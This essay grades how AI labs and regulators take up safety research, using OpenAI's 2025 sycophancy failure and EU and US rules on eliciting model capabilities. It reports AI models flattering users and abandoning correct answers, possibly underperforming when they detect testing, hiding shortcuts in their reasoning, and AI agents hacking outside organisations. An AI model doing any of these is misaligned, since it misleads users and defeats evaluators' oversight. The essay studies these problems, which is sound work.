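A more recent review, *Instruments measuring evidence-based practice behavior, attitudes, and self-efficacy among healthcare professionals* (2023), assesses questionnaires against COSMIN, standards that also cover measurement error. It concerns clinicians' own practice, so it does not address the shortage of studies surveying officials. Only five of the 97 studies in the 2011 review surveyed people who make decisions for health organisations.

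Squires and colleagues also found no evidence that any of the 60 measures could detect a change in use over time. Few studies had tried to measure such a change. *To what extent do nurses use research in clinical practice?* (2011) reviewed 55 articles, 51 of which surveyed nurses only once. If a ministry trains its staff to use research and their scores stay the same, its managers cannot tell whether the training failed or the questionnaire missed the change.

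## How would the ladder grade an AI lab? The case of research on sycophancy

Squires and colleagues found 60 measures of research use in healthcare, but a limited search found no published attempt to apply a utilization scale to AI safety research. The nearest work counts what AI companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts the research that three companies publish into 11 categories, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) analyses 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. These counts don't measure use, because a company could publish safety research that its product teams never act on.

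The grades below are therefore only an illustration. They apply Knott and Wildavsky's seven stages to one finding and two labs (companies that develop the most advanced AI models). The finding is that training an AI assistant on human approval can make it sycophantic, meaning that it flatters people and agrees with them too readily.

### What would count as evidence?

Outsiders can't see whether a lab's staff have read a paper, but they can look for evidence in what the company publishes, including rules for how its models should behave, safety reports on new models, and explanations of what went wrong after a failure. For each stage, the table gives the least evidence that would justify it and a similar example that would not.

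| Stage | Least evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | A sign that the finding reached someone at the lab | The paper is free to read online |
| Cognition | The lab or its staff describe the finding correctly | The paper appears in a list of references |
| Reference (changed outlook) | The lab explains the problem differently than before, in line with the finding | The lab starts using the researchers' word for the problem |
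| Effort | Staff press for a change in practice or build a test for the problem | Staff mention the problem in a talk |
| Adoption | A published rule for the lab's models covers the problem | The lab promises in general terms to build honest AI |
| Implementation | A regular training step targets the problem, or a test for it can block a release | The lab plans to introduce either |
| Impact | Measurements show less of the behaviour in a model the public uses | A research model gets a better score |

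A grader assesses each stage separately, because a lab may not pass through them in order. The evidence also needs a date, so that the grader can compare the lab before and after an event.

A lab can write a rule for its models without naming the papers behind it, so the table uses Shafer's definition of adoption rather than the stricter one from de Goede and colleagues, which requires influence. The grade therefore doesn't show whether the research prompted the lab's actions.

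### The finding

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked the assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then asked again with a hint that the user liked or disliked the text. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it. When the researchers challenged correct answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

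Sycophancy probably comes from how companies train assistants. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, this process rewards the assistant for agreeing with them.

Sharma and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percent, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Selecting answers more strongly for a high score from Claude 2's preference model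 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. The team concluded that human preferences probably contributed to sycophancy, and called for training methods that go beyond unaided ratings by non-experts.

The authors worked mainly at Anthropic, so OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an outside user of their research. The authors took the term "sycophancy" from work published in 2021 and 2022 that had already described the problem, and OpenAI's staff could have learned about it there.

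### OpenAI before the April 2025 update

In early 2025 OpenAI greatly expanded its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* that the company wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. The October 2025 version states that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for criticism should get constructive feedback. Sharma and colleagues had tested for both kinds of failure.

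On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that broke this rule. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update after three days.

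Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues had reported a similar tendency in human preferences 18 months earlier.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But that work had not become part of the release process, which included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it and later admitted that this was the wrong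 call.

Under the grading rule, OpenAI had reached adoption, the fifth of seven stages, before it released a model that broke the company's own rule against sycophancy. Anyone who knew only the grade would probably have expected the company to test for sycophancy.

A stricter grader might not give OpenAI even that much credit. Sharma and colleagues had called for a change in training methods, whereas the Model Spec describes how the finished model should behave. If adoption means accepting what the researchers recommended, OpenAI had not reached that stage, and the thumbs-up reward went against their recommendation.

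### OpenAI after the update

In its account of the failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. A promise isn't enough to count as implementation, but the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on its next major model, provided better evidence three months later. OpenAI had scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward in training.

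The company then measured the result on a fixed set of messages that might provoke a sycophantic response. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones.

These figures justify a provisional grade of impact. OpenAI compared the new model with the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, so that unusually bad version did not inflate the gain. However, OpenAI made the measurements itself and describes the figures from real use as preliminary. It also trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. If the test used the same scoring method, some of the improvement may be specific to that method. The report doesn't give the starting level in real use, so the 69 percent fall could be from 10 percent of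 responses to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

| Stage | Before the April 2025 update | After the release of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | Yes: staff had discussed the risk | Yes |
| Cognition | Yes for the behaviour, unclear for its cause | Yes: OpenAI explains that user feedback can favour agreement |
| Reference (changed outlook) | No clear sign: approval from users outweighed testers' doubts | Yes: OpenAI accepts that users' approval can mislead it |
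| Effort | Unclear: staff researched related problems | Yes: staff built a measure of sycophancy |
| Adoption | Yes: the Model Spec has a rule | Yes |
| Implementation | No: there was no release test | Yes: the sycophancy score is a reward in training |
| Impact | No: the update made the model worse | Yes, provisionally |

The "before" column doesn't fit the ladder's order, because OpenAI had a rule but showed no clear sign of a changed outlook. The main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone designed it to, so it is unclear whether this deserves any credit for implementation.

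It is much less clear that the research prompted any of this. Neither OpenAI's account of the failure nor the discussion of sycophancy in the GPT-5 report names any paper. Someone at the company may well have read Sharma and colleagues before writing the rule. But OpenAI did not introduce a release test for sycophancy in the 18 months after their paper appeared, and it was training a model against the behaviour within four months of an embarrassing public failure. The failure alone might have prompted the change. By the stricter definition of de Goede and colleagues, adoption remains unproven.

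### Does the grade still hold in 2026?

A lab's new model can do worse than an earlier one, so a grade for impact needs fresh evidence. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how well six OpenAI models follow the Model Spec as a whole. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the test prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent. The two newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84 and 87 percent.

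This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about sycophancy because the 596 prompts cover 225 points, or fewer than three prompts per point. Guo and Wolfe describe the test as low-resolution. They also expected some improvement simply because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since it trained the older models. They call the Model Spec a "north star", which supports grading adoption and implementation separately.

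Emotional reliance is a clearer example of research becoming routine. In May 2025 it was a research topic outside the release process. By October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company had created a set of tests for it. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 safety report from OpenAI, shows the company still using such a test. The new model did slightly worse than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI released the model. We can't tell from this case whether a large decline would have stopped the release.

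OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. OpenAI introduced the tests when it was preparing to give employees coding agents with dangerous hacking abilities, so they don't show that a poor sycophancy score could block ChatGPT's next update. The card also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

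OpenAI's impact grade therefore still rests mainly on its 2025 figures. The later documents show that the company has kept testing for related problems, but they are weaker evidence that sycophancy itself has stayed low.

### When the finding changes

Newer research also complicates the grade. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right, and count it as sycophantic only when the user needed correction or a more qualified answer. They used this distinction to re-examine the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

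They used three collections of human choices between answers, including HH-RLHF, the source of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues had analysed. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on people from five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable answers came from cases where the user was right.

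However, the collections differed when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the study classed as invalid. Voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Thumbs-up data also comes from ordinary users, so Chatbot Arena may be the better guide to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

The study also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had likewise seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

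Bhattacharjee and colleagues narrow the original explanation without rejecting it, and the ladder cannot account for this. A lab that stopped using human ratings after reading the 2023 paper would get full marks for implementation. On the 2026 evidence, it might have done better to choose its raters more carefully and check which kinds of agreement their ratings rewarded.

### Grading Meta

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did their work at Meta, so their paper is also evidence about Meta's uptake. They cite the 2023 study and describe its results, which is enough for the reception and cognition stages. Their view of sycophancy is more complicated than the story about human feedback, but the paper can't show that the 2023 study changed how anyone at Meta thought, so it is unclear whether Meta reached the reference stage.

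The team reached the effort stage by building a test of 3,298 messages and recommending that developers audit and rebalance their training data. Adoption would require a rule for Meta's own products, but the team only advised developers in general. Its training experiment used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to compare grading instructions that encouraged sycophancy with ones that suppressed it, and was not a regular step in training Meta's products.

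Based on this paper, Meta reaches the fourth stage, effort, and OpenAI reaches the seventh. That does not mean OpenAI's models flatter people less than Meta's. A published Meta rule against sycophancy would raise its grade, and OpenAI might have disclosed far less about its process if the April 2025 update had not failed so publicly.

### Asking the staff

Lab employees could provide some of the missing evidence. A survey of them should ask about one finding and request dates, whereas the survey of Canadian officials covered research in general. The next table adapts the six questions from that survey to research on sycophancy and human approval.

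| Stage | Question | Who could answer | What they might have to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | When did you first receive research showing that training on human approval can cause sycophancy? | Anyone who trains, tests or approves models | Very little |
| Cognition | Have you read it, and how would you explain the finding? | The same people | Very little |
| Discussion | When did you take part in a meeting about what it means for your lab's models? | Training, testing and release staff | Which model they discussed and what they decided |
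| Reference (citation) | Which internal documents have you cited it in, and when? | People who write training plans and release reviews | The documents |
| Effort | What changes have you proposed because of it, and when? | Researchers, testers and authors of model rules | Proposals that the lab rejected |
| Influence | Which decisions about training or release did it change, and when? | People who approve training plans and releases | The decision and the reasons for it |

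The results would depend heavily on who took the survey. In April 2025, an OpenAI researcher working on emotional reliance might have read, discussed and cited research on sycophancy, while someone responsible for release tests might never have seen it. Averaging their answers would hide the gap between research and release that OpenAI later described. Reporting the answers separately for each role would be more useful.

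The Canadian surveys didn't ask about impact, but a survey of lab staff could also cover it, since OpenAI measured how common sycophantic responses were in real use. The survey could ask for that figure before and after a change in training, though only the few people with access to the data could supply it.

Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle near the top of the ladder. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that publishing safety research can help a company's competitors, and details of how a lab trains its models might do the same. Employees may also hesitate to report that their lab ignored a warning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Leaving out names would offer employees little protection if only three people had attended the meeting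 they described.

An outside interviewer could read the internal documents and publish only the stage and the date. The public would learn, for example, that a lab first cited the research in a release review in March 2025, without seeing the review. The lab would still have to give the interviewer access, and labs that make little use of research have less reason to agree.

### How public ratings differ

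The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, already grades labs more broadly. The summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts share the grading, and each decides how much weight to give the indicators. The Institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades to get an overall grade. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+.

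The index grades a company's practices whether or not research prompted them. One indicator covers whether a company publishes detailed guidance on how its models should behave. OpenAI would deserve the same credit for its Model Spec even if nobody there had read a paper on sycophancy. Users who want to know how safe a lab is have little reason to care where its practices came from, so the index is more useful to them than the ladder. But a funder can't use it to find out whether research on sycophancy made any difference.

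Even the indicators about research do not measure uptake. One measures whether a company publishes research relevant to extreme risks, and another measures how much it supports outside researchers, for example with money or access to its models. A lab could do well on both while the staff who release its models ignored the results.

The two kinds of grade can also move in different directions. OpenAI's overall grade in the index fell from C+ in winter 2025 to C in summer 2026, but the documents discussed here show no decline in its uptake of research on sycophancy over that period. A broad grade can fall for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, such as safety commitments or military contracts.

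Both methods depend largely on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record, and five replied. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Still, it publishes its evidence for each company twice a year and keeps most indicators the same. Someone grading a lab on the ladder could use those records to narrow down when the lab published a rule or introduced a test.

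## How would the ladder grade a government agency? The case of drawing out a model's full abilities

The seven stages can also be used to grade a government agency, although an agency mostly uses safety research to tell other organisations what to do. The example here is the finding that tests understate what an AI model can do unless testers make a serious effort to draw out its abilities, a process researchers call elicitation.

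### Why tests fall short

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a computer system. They type a plain request, let the model try once and record a failure. A criminal with the same model could give it hacking tools, reword the request, let it work longer and try again as often as he liked. The test result would reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability.

How far a test falls short depends on the model and the task, but repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

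chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds one time in five has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts, and one that succeeds one time in twenty has a 92 percent chance in fifty attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so they are too high if the model keeps failing for the same reason. Extra attempts also help an attacker only if he can tell when one has worked.

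Some testing already tries to draw out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight companies report their elicitation efforts. The methods it records include "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and flexible limits on how much text a model may process.

Further attempts may not help if the model does badly on purpose, for example because it detects that it is being tested. Testers then need other ways to find out what it can do.

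### How the finding entered a European rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

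Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets the requirement on elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects customers to use the model. Examples include more computing time, better prompts, tools, extra training, and scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a task in steps.

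The standard is the state of the art, so it rises as methods improve. A company could comply in 2025, keep the same tests and no longer comply in 2028.

Outside experts wrote this requirement. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these groups covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, and the chairs revised the text after reviewing comments on the second draft. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, so the elicitation requirement probably came from that group.

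The route from research to policy was unusually short here because the people who knew the research drafted the rule themselves. No official had to receive a report, read it and persuade a superior. But the list of chairs doesn't show which studies of elicitation, if any, changed the text. Some drafters may have learned of the problem by testing models themselves.

### Grading the AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The table shows how far it has taken up the elicitation finding as of late 2026, with separate evidence for each stage, as with the labs.

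| Stage | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | The Commission published a Code that names the problem | Yes, by July 2025 |
| Cognition | The Code describes the problem correctly, but outside experts wrote it | Yes for the drafters, unclear for the staff |
| Reference (changed outlook) | This would require a record of what the staff believed before | Unclear |
| Effort | The drafters put the finding into a rule | Yes for the drafters, unclear for the staff |
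| Adoption | Appendix 3.2 requires strong elicitation | Yes, in a voluntary code |
| Implementation | The office has questioned companies and appointed a scientific adviser | Begun, but not shown for elicitation |
| Impact | This would require a comparison of companies' tests before and after the rule | Not shown |

The middle of the table is weak because the ladder was designed for a decision-maker who learns something and then acts on it. Here, the drafters understood the finding but could not issue the rule. The Commission issued it, but its officials may have trusted the drafters without understanding why repeated attempts matter.

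Even the grade for adoption is open to argument, though the Code seems to earn it in Shafer's sense, where a governing body accepts at least one recommendation. The Code is the Commission's published account of good testing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act, so a grader who counts only binding rules would withhold adoption. But a company that chooses another route still has to show that its approach meets the same legal duties.

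### From rule to supervision

For a lab, implementation means changing its own tests. A regulator implements a rule mainly by checking whether other organisations follow it, and it may have to wait for the legal power to do so. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no release test for it, which suggested that the company had neglected the problem. The AI Office's one-year wait was written into the law, so it is not evidence of how seriously the staff took the research.

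The office can now demand documents (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's global turnover or €15 million.

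Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. These steps count as supervision, but they count as implementation of this finding only if someone asks how hard each company tried to draw out its model's abilities and knows enough to judge the answer.

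The office then turned some of its attention to incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessment in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These requests show officials following up recent safety concerns, though not about elicitation.

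In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three civil society groups urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the office had done little more than ask questions by late November. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results.

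Checking elicitation would take skilled people. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafters of the Code, in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. That would be between two and seven staff per company, if they did nothing else. That many may be enough to read test reports closely, but repeating the tests properly for every new model would be much harder.

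### What would count as impact?

The research found that tests understate what models can do. The rule has an impact if companies' tests measure those abilities more accurately, which depends on testers the AI Office does not employ.

Higher scores alone would not show that the finding had been used. Suppose a company reports that its 2025 model solved 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks and its 2027 model solved 60 percent. The newer model may be more capable, the testers may have tried harder, or both. A drop in scores would be no easier to interpret. Successful use of this finding would at first make models look more dangerous, whereas in most areas of policy a regulator hopes to see the measure of danger fall.

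A better measure is the gap between the company's result and what a skilled outside team gets from the same model. The AI Office could use its power under Article 92 to rerun a company's test with more attempts and better tools. If the company had reported 30 percent and the office got 50, the company's test understated the model's abilities by at least 20 points. If the gap had shrunk to 5 points two years later, with the outside team working just as hard, that would be good evidence of impact, though the company might have changed its tests for reasons other than the rule.

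The office would also need to learn about problems promptly. According to the Yicai report, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. An agency that relies on company blog posts can't say much about how well companies test their models.

### Is the user the agency or the lab?

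The AI Office can use the finding to decide what to require of companies, and a lab can use it to design a test. A single grade for "Europe" would mix the two, so a grader should keep a separate record for each.

One record can change without the other. A rule requiring state-of-the-art methods presupposes that some testers already use them, so a leading lab could have reached implementation before the Commission adopted anything. In that case, the rule changed little at that lab, and its main effect might be on companies that had been testing less thoroughly. A funder that credited the Code with all the good elicitation it found in 2026 would be counting work that labs were doing anyway.

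A rule can also help the research spread to labs. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework for labs, drawing on the Code. The framework includes state-of-the-art elicitation, so that developers don't underestimate their models. A lab that copied this provision would reach adoption even if no one there had read a paper on elicitation.

If the AI Office evaluates models itself, it becomes a direct user of the research. Its testers then face the same problem as a lab's testers in drawing out a model's full abilities, and a quick test with one attempt per task would fall short of the Code's standard. The office could therefore reach adoption in its rules without reaching it in its own testing. This would be hard to see from its published documents, since the Code describes what companies must do.

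### The American framework

The United States took a different approach in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, told several agencies to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement.

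Elicitation matters here because the test decides which models the government examines further. Suppose a model is covered if it solves half of the tasks, and one model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task per attempt. It would score about 20 percent with one attempt per task and not be covered, but with five attempts it would score about 67 percent and be covered. The review could also be too short to identify potential risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

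It is unknown whether the government's testers take any of this into account. The administration finished the framework by August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office could have trouble testing American models before release.

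The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement in September. The government did release an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages: the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners with early access to a covered model. The government argues, among other grounds, that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

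These fragments support very few grades.

| Stage | What is public | Grade on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | The order requires consultation with the federal standards institute, NIST, which had earlier agreements to test models | Likely, but undated |
| Cognition, reference and effort | No account of how officials designed the tests | Cannot be graded |
| Adoption | A framework exists, but its text is secret | Cannot be graded |
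| Implementation | Messages show that partners were getting early access | Cannot be graded |
| Impact | The government has delayed or restricted releases | Cannot be graded |

For implementation, the 28 messages are evidence that part of the process is running. But they concern who gets early access, and a government could handle that efficiently while testing models badly.

The restrictions on releases don't show that research had an effect either. Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article for the Center for American Progress, that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration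 had reportedly approved it. The government plainly influenced the companies, but all of this happened before the date on the framework. The government's decisions could have rested on careful tests, on the companies' own reports or on political judgement.

In Europe anyone can read the rule, but there is little sign yet of what the office does with it. The US government has visibly changed what companies release, but outsiders can't see its rule. The American agencies should be graded "unknown" above reception, because a zero would imply that they ignore the research, when the NSA's testers may be better at elicitation than anyone in Brussels.

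Asking the labs might not fill the gap, because developers themselves may get limited insight into how the government evaluates their models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

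Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But De Mooy points out that export-control rules have combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods for decades. The government could likewise publish a requirement that reviewers give models tools and repeated attempts. Outsiders could then grade adoption without seeing the tasks or results. To grade implementation, someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general, would have to confirm that reviewers follow the requirement.

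### Who should answer for an agency?

Suppose the AI Office agreed to a survey about elicitation. Its lead scientific adviser might have read all the research, while the lawyers who write the information requests had never heard of it. The agency's grade would depend on who answered the survey.

Averaging the staff's answers doesn't solve this, because what matters is whether the people who do the relevant work know the finding. Suppose six of the evaluation unit's 36 staff design its tests, and only those six have read the research. The average is 17 percent, yet research informs every test. If only the other 30 had read it, the average would be 83 percent and the tests would be no better.

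The choice is harder when several agencies share a task. The American order gives joint responsibility to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, in consultation with NIST and others. A NIST scientist could truthfully say that she had received, read and discussed the research on elicitation and pressed colleagues to use it. But the NSA's director, who makes the decision, might never have heard her advice. Her answers would describe only one participant, so they should not be used to grade the whole government.

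A similar question applies to advisers. Leaders of the AI Act's Scientific Panel met the AI Office's other advisory bodies in November 2026. The panel's members may understand elicitation better than most of the office's staff, but their knowledge doesn't count as the office's until it affects what the staff do.

As with the labs, a survey should ask different people about different stages and report the answers by role. For adoption, the grader should look at the rule. For implementation, the best evidence comes from the people who handled the most recent evaluations and the records of what they did.

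In a small office, there is a particular risk that a practice depends on one person. If a test designer gives models repeated attempts out of habit and nobody has written this down, the practice may end when she leaves. A grader could interview someone who has recently taken over such a job. If the office's written instructions taught the newcomer how to draw out a model's abilities, the agency itself has put the research into practice.

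## Where would the grades for labs and agencies be wrong?

A grader who follows the definitions carefully can still grade a lab or an agency too high or too low for its real depth of use. Some changes in use also leave the grade the same, or alter it in a way nobody could interpret.

### Grades that are too high

An organisation can earn credit for citing research it doesn't use, because a citation is enough to reach the reference stage in the Canadian surveys. Suppose a lab's safety report cites a paper showing that a test is unreliable, then relies on that test two pages later. Someone counting citations would record uptake of a finding that the lab ignored. One check is to ask whether the lab would have done anything differently if the paper had found the opposite. If not, the citation deserves no credit beyond reception.

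A grade can also be too high because an organisation has a rule but doesn't carry it out. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because penalties may teach the model to hide a shortcut instead of avoiding it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the written reasoning for shortcuts. The run was small and "not part of any production model", according to Google's safety report (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), so it is weak evidence about Google's usual practice. But outsiders know about the lapse only because Google disclosed it, and a lab that never looked for such accidents would have had none to report.

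Google's model cards are a more public example. A model card is a short document about an AI model's abilities and limits. A 2019 paper proposed the idea, and Google says that it and the rest of the industry adopted it. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that April that the company had published the model's card weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the card "meager". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the release broke promises Google had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. PauseAI is a campaign group, so a grader should check that charge against the text of the promises, but the delay is enough to affect the grade. Someone who checked a year later would find a model card and record implementation, even though people who used the model in its first weeks had to do without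 the card.

Public documents can also make a practice look better than it is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff who had read the company's internal version of the report agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A grader working from the public version would probably have given Anthropic too much credit for using research on monitoring.

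A public statement can be accurate and still leave out important doubts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of the same Anthropic report describe AI's effect on the speed of the company's research. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. If a rule takes effect at two, a grader needs to know how close the estimate is.

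### Grades that are too low

The ladder underrates organisations that reject research for good reasons. Suppose one lab reads a paper proposing a new safety test, tries it on old models and finds that it doesn't predict which ones misbehaved. The lab drops the test and gets no further than the effort stage. A second lab adopts the same test without checking it and reaches the implementation stage. The first lab made better use of the paper, and its decision would be more useful to the paper's authors.

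Secrecy lowers grades too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Labs implement much safety research by changing how they train models, so the details they most want to protect are often the evidence of implementation. The amount they withhold also varies, so a grader can't correct for secrecy by adding a fixed amount to every lab's score. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found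 most informative.

A lab or agency may change its outlook without citing any research. After its sycophancy failure, OpenAI changed its view of users' approval but named no research, so a grader who counted citations would have recorded nothing at the reference stage.

### When the user made the finding

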